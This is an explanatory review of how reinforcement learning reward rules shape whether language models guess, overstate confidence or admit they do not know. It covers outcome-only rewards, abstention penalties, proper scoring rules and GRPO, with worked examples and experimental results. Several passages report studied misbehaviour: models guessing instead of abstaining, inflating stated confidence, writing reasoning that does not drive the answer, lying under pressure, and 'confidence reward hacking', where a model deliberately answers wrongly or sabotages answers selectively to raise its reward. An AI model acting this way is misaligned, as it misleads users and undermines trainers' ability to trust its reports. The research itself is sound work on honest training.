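# How grading rules in reinforcement learning affect whether language models admit uncertainty

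## How reinforcement learning grades answers, and how honesty about uncertainty is measured

A large language model is a program that continues text. Its developers first train it to predict the next word in a very large collection of documents, then train it further to follow instructions and answer questions. Much of this further training is now reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, a procedure called the grading rule gives each answer a number (the reward), and an algorithm adjusts the model to make answers with high rewards more probable. If the rule rewards only right answers, a lucky guess gets the same reward as a correct answer based on knowledge, and "I don't know" gets no more than a wrong answer. There is now a fair amount of theory and experiment on whether this makes models guess instead of admitting uncertainty, and whether a different rule would stop it.

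For an open-ended request, such as a draft of a letter, the reward usually comes from a second model, which developers train to predict which answers people prefer. Mathematics and programming allow a simpler method, in which a program checks the answer and the result is the reward. *Tulu 3* (2024), which documents a complete training recipe for open models, introduced the name reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) for this method. In that recipe, a correct answer received 10 points and any other answer received 0.

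In each round of RLVR, the trainer gives the model questions with known answers. The model attempts each question several times, with some randomness in its choice of words so that the attempts differ. Each attempt normally consists of written reasoning followed by a final answer. The check marks the final answers, and the algorithm shifts the model toward the attempts with better marks and away from the others. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a run of 10,400 rounds, each with 32 questions and 16 attempts per question. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The reward gave equal weight to a correct answer and to placing the reasoning and the answer between the right markers, and the content of the reasoning did not affect it.

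### What the check looks at

In mathematics, a program compares the model's final answer with the known answer. For the school-level word problems in *Tulu 3*, the program treated the last number in the model's text as its answer. DeepSeek had its model write the final answer in a box so that a program could find it. In programming, a computer runs the model's code against test cases.

Factual questions are harder to grade because one fact can be worded in many ways. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) required an exact match with the reference text, which takes little computation but marks a correct answer wrong if its wording differs. The usual alternative is to have a second language model grade the answer. *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026) instructs its grader to label each answer correct, incorrect or not attempted. These labels distinguish an abstention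 (declining to answer) from a wrong answer, but the distinction affects training only if the trainer assigns the two labels different points. Under an outcome-only reward, the usual choice, both get zero.

### From reward to update

Most of the experiments in this field use an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). GRPO does not use the reward directly. It compares each attempt with the other attempts at the same question and computes an "advantage":

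advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

If a model attempts one question eight times and two attempts are correct, the rewards are 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0. Their average is 0.25 and their standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), about 0.433. Each correct attempt has an advantage of (1 − 0.25) ÷ 0.433 = +1.73, and each of the other six has (0 − 0.25) ÷ 0.433 = −0.58. The algorithm then makes the text of the two correct attempts more probable and the text of the other six less probable, within limits on how far one update may change the model.

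Suppose one of the six incorrect attempts had instead been "I don't know". Its reward would also be 0 and its advantage −0.58, so training would discourage it as much as a wrong answer. Every part of an attempt gets the same advantage, so a false step in one of the two correct attempts would get +1.73.

When all eight attempts fail, the average is 0 and every advantage is zero. Every advantage is also zero when all eight succeed. In *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, Bay and Yearick (2026) show that if the model solves a question with probability p, a group of G attempts is unanimous (all correct or all wrong) with probability p^G + (1 − p)^G. For a question that the model solves one time in twenty, a group of eight is unanimous about two times in three. They estimate that 44% of groups are unanimous on Big-Math, a collection of about 215,000 problems with measured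 solve rates. The training system in *DAPO* (2025) discards unanimous groups and samples more questions until the batch is full.

This has an odd consequence for honesty. On a question that the model never gets right, where "I don't know" would be the best reply, every attempt scores 0 and an outcome-only reward pushes neither for nor against abstaining. The pressure against abstaining comes from the questions that the model sometimes gets right, and any effect on the hopeless ones has to carry over from there. (The division by the standard deviation is not innocent either: Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, traced overconfident probability estimates to it.)

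### Guessing, overstated confidence and fabricated reasoning

People who complain that a model "makes things up" may mean any of three faults. Suppose someone asks a model when a small bridge opened. Based on the model's information, 1871 is the most likely year, but it has only a one in five chance of being right. If the model answers "1871" when it could have declined, it is guessing. If it adds that it is 95% sure, it is overstating its confidence. If it cites town council minutes that appear nowhere in its information, it is fabricating its reasoning. A reply such as "perhaps 1871, but there is only a one in five chance that's right" is still a guess, but it isn't misleading. Whether guessing is a fault depends on how much harm a wrong answer would do.

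These faults can occur separately, so fixing one may not fix the others. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers raised the penalty for wrong answers step by step. The models' stated confidence barely changed, and it matched their results about as well as before. The stated confidence contained usable information, but the models still failed to abstain when the penalty made abstaining the better choice, so the fault in this case was in the decision to answer.

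A model can reach an answer by a poor method without fabricating its reasoning. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (Ren, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) describes a problem that asks for six consecutive primes whose product is a given 32-digit number. A model took the sixth root, tested odd numbers near it and multiplied candidates until the product matched. The paper classes this as a hack because the search replaced the number theory that the problem was meant to test. But the written solution reported the search openly, so it would not deceive a reader about where the answer came from. A solution can mislead when it presents a derivation that the model did not use to reach the answer. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that cut a model's reasoning short at various points and made it answer at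 once. On many tasks the answer hardly changed, which suggests that the model had settled on it before the reasoning began. A check on the final answer cannot detect this.

### Honesty, calibration and accuracy

Accuracy is the share of answers that are correct. Honesty depends on whether what a speaker says matches what the speaker has reason to think, so a speaker can be honest and wrong. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) measured the two separately in *The MASK Benchmark*. They put each model in a situation that favoured a falsehood, then asked it neutral questions about the same matter without that pressure, and counted a contradiction between the answers as a lie. Across 27 models, accuracy rose with the computing power used in training (a rank correlation of 0.87) while honesty tended to fall (−0.60), so a test of factual knowledge is a poor substitute for a test of honesty.

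Honesty about uncertainty means saying what one's information supports and how strongly it supports it. This requires more than saying only what one believes, which is roughly how *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) defines honesty. In *Honesty and Its Limits*, Nejati-Mehr, Friedl and Ward (2026) argue that such a definition demands too little. In one of their examples, Mary's boyfriend asks whether she has seen her ex this week. She replies, truthfully, that the ex has been ill for two weeks, but leaves out that she had a date with him the night before. She has said nothing she disbelieves, yet she has been dishonest because she withheld what her boyfriend plainly wanted to know. A bare "1871" from the model in the bridge example has a similar defect. It may well be the model's best estimate, but the person asking will take it for knowledge.

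A model is calibrated if 70% of the answers to which it gives 70% confidence are correct, and likewise for every other confidence level. Calibration is measured over many answers, so it does not show whether any single answer was honest. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, give the standard example of a model that assigns 60% confidence to every answer and is right 60% of the time. This model is perfectly calibrated, but if it has solid information on half of the questions and almost none on the rest, the uniform 60% hides that difference. A model can also report its confidence faithfully and be poorly calibrated. For example, misleading information may lead it to report 95% confidence in answers that are mostly wrong. Yona and colleagues call such confident errors "honest mistakes", which only more knowledge can fix.

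Some researchers therefore try to measure honesty answer by answer. Yona and colleagues propose that "I am confident" should mean that the model would probably give the same answer if asked again, which anyone can test by repeating the question. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) scores each sentence by the gap between how decisive it sounds and an estimate of the model's internal confidence. Such scores are only as good as that estimate. Measuring calibration requires only a stated confidence and a grade for each answer, which is presumably why the training experiments commonly use it.

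### Three measures on ten answers

Suppose a model answers ten questions. It gives 90% confidence on five of them and gets four right. It gives 50% confidence on the other five and gets two right, so its overall accuracy is 60%.

Expected calibration error (ECE) groups answers into bins by confidence and averages the gaps between each bin's average confidence and its accuracy, weighting each bin by its size. Here the upper bin has an average confidence of 0.9 and an accuracy of 0.8, and the lower bin has an average confidence of 0.5 and an accuracy of 0.4. Both gaps are 0.1, so the ECE is 0.1.

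The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the result, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The four right answers at 90% add 0.01 each, the wrong answer at 90% adds 0.81, and the five answers at 50% add 0.25 each, whether right or wrong. The total is 2.10, and dividing by the ten answers gives a Brier score of 0.21. Lower is better, as with ECE.

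*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) as a bet. Someone draws one right and one wrong answer at random and bets that the right one has the higher confidence. AUROC is the share of such bets they would win, counting a tie as half a win. In the example, six right and four wrong answers make 24 pairs, of which 12 are wins, 10 are ties and 2 are losses. This gives an AUROC of 17/24, or about 0.71, compared with 0.5 for random guessing.

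Now keep the ten answers and their marks, and change only what the model says about them.

| Confidence that the model states | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% on five answers, 50% on five | 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.71 |
| 60% on all ten | 0 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| 100% on all ten | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.50 |

The model that states 60% confidence every time has the best ECE, although its statements don help a reader choose which answers to trust. It ranks behind the first model on both the Brier score and AUROC. AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences, so a model can raise all of them by the same amount without changing its score. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, add that ECE changes with the choice of bins, which researchers rarely justify. They also found no calibration figure in any of the public reports on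 nine recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

Yona and colleagues simulated a well-calibrated model with an AUROC of 0.71 and an error rate of 25%. To reduce its error rate to 5% by abstaining on doubtful questions, the model had to withhold 52% of its correct answers.

A model that always says "100%" puts every answer in one bin with a confidence of 1, so its ECE equals its error rate. Its Brier score is the same, because each wrong answer scores 1 and each right answer scores 0. If the model's accuracy rises from 60% to 70%, its ECE falls from 0.40 to 0.30, even though it still says "100%" every time.

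Damani and colleagues trained a model with an outcome-only reward on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several paragraphs. Accuracy rose from 39.7% to 63.0% and ECE fell from 0.53 to 0.37. However, the trained model's error rate and Brier score were also 0.37, and its AUROC had fallen from 0.54 to 0.50. These are the figures of a model that claims certainty about every answer, so an ECE means little unless it is compared with the error rate.

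### Five kinds of grading rule

The Brier score, unlike ECE and AUROC, is an average of separate costs, one for each answer, so a trainer can build it into the reward itself. That is one of five ways of grading that researchers have tried:

- An outcome-only reward pays 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for anything else, abstentions included.
- An abstention reward places "I don't know" between the two, for example with 1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer.
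- A confidence-scoring reward pays for a correct answer and also for how well the stated confidence fits the result.
- Partial credit pays for an incomplete solution, such as a program that passes six of ten unit tests.
- A process reward pays for the quality of the reasoning steps as well as, or instead of, the final answer.

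## Theory: when guessing earns more than admitting ignorance

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), by three researchers at OpenAI and one at Georgia Tech, gives the best-known account of why an outcome-only rule encourages guessing. It compares language models to students taking an exam where a blank answer scores the same as a wrong one. *Nature* published a revised version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, in 2026. Both versions use "hallucination" to mean a plausible falsehood.

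Suppose a question has a finite number of possible answers, at least one of which is correct. If a right answer scores 1 and anything else, including abstaining, scores 0, then abstaining is never the best reply. The chances of each possible answer being right add up to at least 1, so some answer must have a chance above zero, however little the model knows. The expected score of giving that answer equals its chance of being right, which is more than the 0 for abstaining.

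Guessing can have only a tiny advantage over abstaining. *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), OpenAI's summary for general readers, gives the example of a stranger's birthday, which a random date has a 1 in 365 chance of matching. Over 3,650 such questions, a model that always guesses would score about ten points and give about 3,640 false birthdays. It would still rank above a model that always abstains, which would score zero.

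The summary also compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The older o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong and abstained on 1%, while gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong and abstained on 52%. The older model has higher accuracy, but it would score lower than gpt-5-thinking-mini if the grading rule deducted even a twentieth of a point for each wrong answer.

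### The threshold that a penalty sets

Suppose a right answer scores 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −L, where L is the penalty. A model with probability p of being right expects this from answering:

p − L(1 − p) = (1 + L)p − L

This is above zero when p is greater than L/(1 + L). That value is the correctness threshold, t. Turned round, the penalty for a desired threshold is L = t/(1 − t). For a model that is 30% sure of its answer, the four penalties that Kalai and colleagues use as examples give:

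| Penalty L | Threshold t | Expected score for answering | Score for abstaining | Better reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0 | Answer |
| 1 | 0.50 | −0.4 | 0 | Abstain |
| 3 | 0.75 | −1.8 | 0 | Abstain |
| 9 | 0.90 | −6.0 | 0 | Abstain |

The model breaks even at a penalty of about 0.43. (The 2025 preprint gives a penalty of 2 for the 75% threshold, which is a slip. The *Nature* version has 3.)

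A trainer can get the same behaviour without negative scores by giving 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and t for an abstention. Answering then scores p on average, so it is better than abstaining when p exceeds t. Adding L to every score in the penalty rule and dividing by 1 + L produces this rule. The 30% model would average 0.3 for answering in every row of the table, compared with 0, 0.5, 0.75 or 0.9 for abstaining. Both rules produce the same advantages in GRPO, because its advantage formula cancels the addition and the division.

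Some rules combine a penalty with a payment for abstaining. Chen and Li (2026), in *Decoupling Solving from Abstention*, give a formula that converts such a rule into a single equivalent penalty. In terms of the threshold, it amounts to:

t = (score for abstaining − score for a wrong answer) ÷ (score for a right answer − score for a wrong answer)

With 1 for a right answer, 0.5 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer, the threshold is 1.5 ÷ 2, or 75%.

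A negative score for errors discourages guessing only if abstaining scores better than being wrong. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) describes the usual training reward as +1 for a correct response and −1 otherwise, so "I don't know" scores the same as a wrong answer. The numerator of the formula is then −1 − (−1) = 0, and the threshold is zero. The 30% model expects −0.4 from guessing and gets −1 for abstaining. This is the outcome-only reward with every score doubled and lowered by one, which leaves the threshold unchanged. If abstaining scored 0 instead, the threshold would be 50%, the value that *TIAR* (2026) derives for the abstention reward of +1, 0 and −1.

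### Chow's reject option

This arithmetic dates back at least to Chow (1970), who worked out in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* when a pattern recognition system should decline to classify an input. For example, a machine that reads postcodes might hand a doubtful envelope to a clerk. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2023), in *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers*, restate the problem in terms of losses. If an error has a loss of 1 and a rejection has a loss of ε, the system should reject whenever its chance of error exceeds ε. A credit of 0.75 for abstaining is a loss of 0.25 compared with a right answer, so ε is 1 − t.

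Chow's version requires someone to set a penalty for declining to answer, which is often hard. Franc and colleagues prove that the same kind of strategy is optimal when the goal is instead to answer as many questions as possible while keeping the error rate below a limit, or to make as few errors as possible while answering a fixed share of the questions. In each case, the best system declines the questions whose risk of error is above a cut-off.

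Chow's rule depends on accurate probabilities, however. *Multiple Reject Thresholds*, a paper on classifying remote-sensing images, shows that the rule stops giving the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities contain errors. The same would apply to a language model. Suppose a model is right on only 60% of the answers to which it assigns a 90% chance of being correct. At a penalty of 3, it would give all those answers, since 90% is above the 75% threshold, and lose an average of 0.6 points on each. According to *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026), the scoring rule provides an incentive but does not ensure that the model can accurately estimate its chance of success.

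### Stating the rule in the question

Penalties for wrong answers have a long history in human exams, including India's JEE and earlier versions of the American SAT. Candidates in those exams are told the penalty, but evaluators of language models have usually applied it when marking without stating it in the question. The size of the penalty determines whether guessing is worthwhile. If a correct answer earns 1 point, answering with 60% confidence has an expected score of 0.2 points when the penalty is 1, and −3 points when the penalty is 9. A model that isn't told the penalty has to infer it from the context or fall back on habits from training. Kalai and colleagues point out that no single model can then be best in general, unless it is always right, because a cautious model scores higher under some penalties and a bold one under others.

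The proposed remedy, which the *Nature* version calls an "open rubric", is to state the scoring rule in the question. For example, the instruction might say that a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 3 and "I don't know" earns 0, so the model should answer only if it is more than 75% sure. If wrong answers carry no penalty, the model is instructed to give its best guess. At every threshold, the best policy is then to answer when the chance of being right exceeds the threshold and otherwise say "I don't know". The preprint calls this behavioural calibration. An evaluator can check it by comparing accuracy and error rates across thresholds, without asking the model to state a probability.

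Kalai and colleagues want this applied to the mainstream benchmarks. They argue that a few special hallucination tests have little effect while the popular tests reward guessing. Nine of the ten influential benchmarks they reviewed gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, has a language model mark replies out of ten, and under its marking guide an honest "I don't know" may well score lower than a fair answer with factual errors.

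The proposal has a limitation, which the authors acknowledge. Real users rarely say how sure a model should be before it answers, so a good assistant would have to judge for itself how much harm a made-up answer could do. Inventing a meaning for an acronym usually does little harm, but inventing a weight limit for a lift could do a great deal. A test with an open rubric measures only whether the model acts on stakes that someone else has set.

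Telling a model the penalty does not guarantee that the model will act on it. When Kalai and colleagues tried open rubrics on four released models, abstention rose with the stated threshold in all cases but one. But *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* found that other models barely responded to penalties ranging from 0.1 to 100. He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, therefore trained a model to follow the stated threshold.

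### Why some facts leave only a guess

Pretraining, the initial stage of next-word prediction, is unlikely to teach a model nearly everything, so the choice between guessing and abstaining matters. A model can learn spelling from examples because spelling follows patterns, but it can't work out a stranger's birthday from their name. For facts of this kind, *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) derives a lower limit on errors, which the later papers extend to cover questions and abstentions. The limit relies on a statistical estimate that goes back to Alan Turing: the share of observations in a sample that occur exactly once is close to the probability that the next observation will be something new. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear only once, then about 20% of the birthdays the model might have to supply never appeared at all. A model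 that has matched the statistics of its training text will still produce dates for them, about as often as that text gives dates, and nearly all will be wrong. The exact bound is slightly lower than 20%. For a billion training examples and 364 wrong dates per person, it is about 19%, minus a term for how poorly calibrated the model is. The bound applies to the model as pretraining leaves it. Later training can teach the model to abstain on these questions, but this makes it less well calibrated.

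*Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) objects that hallucination comes from the nature of generative language models, and that incentives shape behaviour without providing grounding. It is right about grounding, since no scoring rule can supply a birthday the model doesn't know. But a scoring rule can change whether the model guesses a date anyway, which is the part Kalai and colleagues attribute to incentives. The remaining disagreement is over whether models have a usable signal of their own ignorance, which needs to be tested by experiment.

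### From evaluation to training

Kalai and colleagues write mainly about evaluation. They argue that developers choose data, methods and finished models by their benchmark scores, so a benchmark that rewards guessing favours models that guess. This influence is indirect, and OpenAI says evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations". The connection is closer in reinforcement learning, because the score is the reward. An outcome-only reward has the same form as a right-or-wrong exam, so the same arithmetic applies. Vempala (2025) makes this connection explicitly in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a talk on the work. He also calls the work "entirely theoretical".

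The arithmetic identifies the best policy under a rule, but training may not reach it, because training adjusts a model gradually in response to the attempts it happens to make. Chen and Li study this process in a simplified model that tracks how often the language model attempts a question and how often its attempts succeed. Under an outcome-only reward, the attempt rate always rises toward 100%, as the exam argument predicts. With a penalty of 1 for wrong answers, the attempt rate falls while the success rate is below 50%, but the success rate improves only through attempts. The outcome therefore depends on whether the success rate reaches 50% before attempts die out. For one assumed speed of learning and a starting success rate of 20%, a model that begins by attempting half the questions eventually answers everything correctly. If it begins by attempting a quarter of them, its attempt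 rate falls toward zero and its success rate stalls at about 31%.

Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, prove that training can also make a model abstain on questions it can already answer. If answering everything would lose points on average, training lowers the model's general tendency to answer. All questions share that tendency, so the model may abstain even where its chance of being correct is well above the threshold. In their analysis, this would not happen to a model that could learn a separate decision for each question.

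GRPO also distorts the incentive to abstain, because it divides by the standard deviation of the rewards in each group of attempts. In a group with one wrong answer and seven abstentions, the wrong answer gets an advantage of −2.65 whether the penalty is 1 or 9. One right answer among seven abstentions gets +2.65. He and colleagues show that the size of the penalty has no effect on the advantages in any group with only two different rewards. Che and colleagues find that when answers are so rare that a group seldom contains more than one, training pushes the model to answer whenever its chance of being right is above 50%, whatever threshold the designer intended. With a penalty of 4.5, the threshold should be 82%, so the model learns to answer many questions on which it should abstain.

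### Overstated confidence needs another explanation

The exam argument predicts that a model will guess, but not that it will claim to be sure. Suppose two attempts at the bridge question both answer "1871", one with 95% confidence and the other with 20%. An outcome-only reward gives them the same score, whether the answer is right or wrong. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) describes such a reward as ignoring the model's confidence, and so doing nothing to discourage confident errors in particular. By the same reasoning, it does not reward exaggerated confidence either. Yet *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) reports that a model's average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98 during this kind of training.

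Models' overconfidence may partly predate reinforcement learning. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) traces a substantial share of overstated confidence to a small set of internal components that respond little to whether the answer is correct, and suggests that training after pretraining may strengthen the bias. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that models also start reinforcement learning with their stated confidence in a narrow range and rarely try low values, so even a well-designed reward has few low-confidence answers to reinforce.

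That would explain why confidence starts high and stays there, but not why it rises. One plausible cause is that GRPO gives every word of an attempt the same advantage. If confident attempts are right more often than hesitant ones, training reinforces the confident wording along with the right answers, and the model may then use that wording on questions it gets wrong.

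## Theory: how to reward a stated probability without rewarding wrong answers

An outcome-only reward ignores stated confidence. The natural fix is to have the model state a probability with its answer and to base the reward on both. But some formulas encourage the model to exaggerate, and under others a deliberately wrong answer earns the most reward.

The simplest formula penalizes the model by the gap between its stated confidence and the result (1 if right, 0 if wrong), without squaring the gap as the Brier score does. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of being right. If it says 60%, the penalty is 0.4 when right and 0.6 when wrong, an average of 0.48. If it says 100%, the penalty is 0 when right and 1 when wrong, an average of 0.40. Exaggerating lowers the average penalty, so training with this formula would teach the model to exaggerate.

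### Proper scoring rules

A scoring rule is proper if stating the true probability gives the best expected score, whatever that probability is. Forecasters have long used such rules. The two best known, written as rewards for a stated confidence c, are:

| Rule | Reward if right | Reward if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Brier | −(1 − c)² | −c² |
| Log | ln c | ln(1 − c) |

If the true chance of being right is p, the expected Brier reward is

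−p(1 − c)² − (1 − p)c² = −(c − p)² − p(1 − p)

Changing c doesn't affect the last term, and the first term is at its best, zero, when c equals p. In the 60% example, stating 60% scores −0.24 on average, and stating 100% scores −0.40. The log rule is also proper, but it penalizes confident errors far more heavily. Under the log rule, the penalty for a wrong answer is 4.6 at 99% confidence and 9.2 at 99.99%, and it has no upper limit. The Brier penalty never exceeds 1.

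Neither rule rewards a correct answer in itself. Under the Brier rule, an honest model with a 60% chance of being right scores −0.24 on average, while one with no chance scores 0, the best possible score. Any model can therefore get the top score by writing nonsense and stating 0% confidence.

### One point for a right answer

Damani and colleagues therefore add a point for correctness. Their reward is the outcome-only reward minus the squared gap between confidence and result, so a right answer earns 1 − (1 − c)² and a wrong one earns −c². The expected reward is

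p − p(1 − c)² − (1 − p)c² = 2pc − c² = p² − (c − p)²

An honest model sets c equal to p and earns p². For the model with a 60% chance of being right, the possible reports compare as follows:

| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 30% | 0.51 | −0.09 | 0.27 |
| 60% | 0.84 | −0.36 | 0.36 |
| 90% | 0.99 | −0.81 | 0.27 |
| 100% | 1 | −1 | 0.20 |

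Damani and colleagues prove that, for any given answer, the expected reward is highest when the stated confidence equals the answer's chance of being right. They also prove that among answers whose confidence is set this way, the one most likely to be right has the highest expected reward, because that reward is p², where p is the chance of being right.

This reward does not teach a model to abstain. If the check counts "I don't know" as a wrong answer, that reply earns at most 0, while a guess with a 10% chance of being right, stated with 10% confidence, earns 0.01 on average. The model should still guess, but with an honest statement of its confidence. In the bridge example, the best reply is "1871" with a stated confidence of 20%.

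### How a heavier penalty backfires

A trainer who cares a lot about calibration might double the Brier term. An honest model then earns

p − 2p(1 − p) = 2p² − p

which is negative whenever p is below 0.5. With a 30% chance of being right, an honest attempt earns −0.12, but a deliberately wrong answer at 0% confidence earns 0. The doubled term is still a proper scoring rule, so it does reward an accurate statement of confidence. But the easiest way to make an accurate statement is to be certain of failing.

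If the Brier term has weight k, giving up earns more expected reward than trying to answer when the model's chance of being right is below 1 − 1/k. Any weight above 1 therefore favors giving up on some questions, and the weight of 1 that Damani and colleagues chose is the largest that avoids this.

The log rule has a worse form of the same fault. With one point added for correctness, a right answer at 1% confidence earns 1 + ln 0.01, or about −3.6, while a wrong answer at 1% confidence loses only 0.01. Trying to answer correctly and stating an honest confidence earns more than giving a deliberately wrong answer at near-zero confidence only if the chance of being right exceeds about 65%. A larger bonus for correctness lowers that threshold but never to zero, because the log penalty for a right answer grows without limit as the stated confidence approaches zero. Damani and colleagues note that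 their proof also holds for any bounded proper rule if the bonus is large enough to offset the largest advantage the confidence term can give a wrong answer over a right one.

### Conditions for a rule that a model cannot game

*On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "confidence reward hacking" for a model that deliberately answers wrongly or gives up, with low confidence, because this gets a higher reward than an honest attempt. A model can always make itself less accurate. If it has a 40% chance of being right, it can answer half the questions properly and write gibberish on the rest, which lowers its chance to 20%. So if a rule gives a model that honestly states its chance of being right a higher average reward when that chance is lower, the model can gain reward by sabotaging its answers.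 Tan and colleagues warn that a model may do this only on some questions, and that a trainer could miss it if overall accuracy still rises.

They set three conditions for a sound rule:

- Interpretability: higher confidence raises the reward for a right answer and lowers it for a wrong one.
- Proper scoring: stating the true probability gives the highest expected reward.
- Best effort: the expected reward of an honest model rises with its chance of being right.

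Interpretability turns out to follow from proper scoring, as they show in an appendix. The difficulty lies in combining the other two.

Their main theorem lets a designer check the conditions on paper. If the stated confidence rises slightly from c, the extra reward for a right answer and the extra loss for a wrong one must be in the ratio (1 − c) to c. At 75% confidence, for example, the extra loss must be three times the extra reward, just as a penalty of 3 produces a 75% threshold for abstaining. A rule that meets this condition is proper. It also rules out sabotage if a right answer earns at least as much as a wrong one at the lowest confidence the model can state.

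At 0% confidence, the reward of Damani and colleagues is 0 whether the answer is right or wrong, so it only just passes. The doubled version fails because it gives −1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The log rule fails because its reward for a right answer goes to minus infinity. An outcome-only reward passes, giving 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, but only in the weak sense that lying or sabotage never increases the reward. It also gives the model no reason to be honest.

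The check also suggests a fix for the log rule. In Tan and colleagues' experiments, a model states a whole number from 0 to 100, which the grader converts to a probability between about 0.5% and 99.5%. Because this probability is never zero, the log penalty has a limit, and multiplying the penalty by about 0.19 keeps it smaller than the point for a correct answer.

### Averaging over abstention thresholds

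Abstention rewards can also lead to the same family of rules. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, first trained a model with a different threshold stated in each question. The model hardly adjusted to it, and abstained too often even at a threshold of zero, where it should always answer. They then had the model state a confidence instead, and calculated what it would have earned at every threshold.

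Suppose the model answers with 60% confidence. At every threshold below 60%, the grader counts this as an answer, which earns 1 if right and −1 if wrong. At every threshold t above 60%, the grader counts it as an abstention, which earns 2t − 1. With these rewards, answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining only when the model's confidence exceeds t. Averaged over all thresholds with equal weight, the abstentions contribute 0.24, and the answers contribute 0.6 if right or −0.6 if wrong. The total is therefore 0.84 for a right answer and −0.36 for a wrong one, as in the table above. At every confidence, this average exactly equals the reward used by Damani and colleagues.

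Such an average encourages honesty because reporting confidence honestly leads to the better of answering and abstaining at each threshold, so no other report can do better on average. Tan and colleagues prove that any weighting of the thresholds gives a rule that meets their conditions, at least in the weak form, as long as no weight is negative and the total is finite. They also prove the converse, that every rule that meets the conditions is such an average plus two fixed amounts, one for right answers and one for wrong answers, with the first at least as large as the second.

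Choosing a rule therefore means choosing which thresholds matter most. Wu and colleagues also tried putting most of the weight on thresholds near 0 and 1, for users who want either a best guess or near certainty. This produced a log rule with capped penalties.

### Rules that lean toward overconfidence or underconfidence

All strictly sound rules have the same best report, but they differ in how much reward a model loses by missing it. Under the reward of Damani and colleagues, a model that states probability c when its chance of being right is p loses (c − p)² in expected reward, so it loses as much by overstating by 20 points as by understating by 20. Other rules penalize the two errors unequally. The rule that Tan and colleagues call the Brier-log hybrid gives c for a right answer and c + ln(1 − c) for a wrong one, which penalizes confident errors very heavily. Tan and colleagues also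 construct a family of rules, Overconfidence-k, that penalizes overstatement less than understatement.

For a model whose true chance of being right is 60%, their formulas give these losses in expected reward:

| Rule | Loss from saying 40% | Loss from saying 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome-only | 0 | 0 |
| Overconfidence-4 | 0.028 | 0.020 |
| Correctness minus Brier | 0.040 | 0.040 |
| Brier-log hybrid | 0.038 | 0.077 |

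Tan and colleagues arrange the rules on a spectrum in this order, with a mirror-image family, Underconfidence-k, between the last two. Outcome-only sits at the overconfident end because the Overconfidence rules approach it as k grows, although it has no lean of its own. A perfect learner would behave identically under every strictly sound rule, but the lean matters for a model that can't estimate its chances exactly, because it determines whether overconfidence or underconfidence is penalized less.

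### The experiments

Tan and colleagues tested the theory mainly on Qwen 2.5 3B Instruct, a small open model. They trained it for 500 rounds with each rule on each of four datasets: the mathematics collections BigMath and DeepMath-103K, HotpotQA, and a variant called HotpotQA-Modified. To make the variant, they removed two of the paragraphs supplied with each question. They removed two irrelevant paragraphs for the easy third of the questions, one relevant and one irrelevant for the medium third, and both relevant ones for the hard third, so the model had to rely on memory for those questions. They dropped GRPO's division by the standard deviation and counted abstentions as wrong answers.

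The resulting accuracies, in percent, were:

| Training reward | BigMath | DeepMath-103K | HotpotQA | HotpotQA-Modified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome-only | 67.4 | 42.4 | 65.7 | 42.0 |
| Brier alone | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Log alone | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Correctness minus doubled Brier | 67.1 | 0.0 | 65.1 | 28.6 |
| Correctness plus log | 63.4 | 0.0 | 64.7 | 9.5 |
| Correctness plus scaled-down log | 66.6 | 43.3 | 65.4 | 41.9 |
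| Correctness minus Brier | 66.8 | 40.6 | 65.0 | 41.7 |
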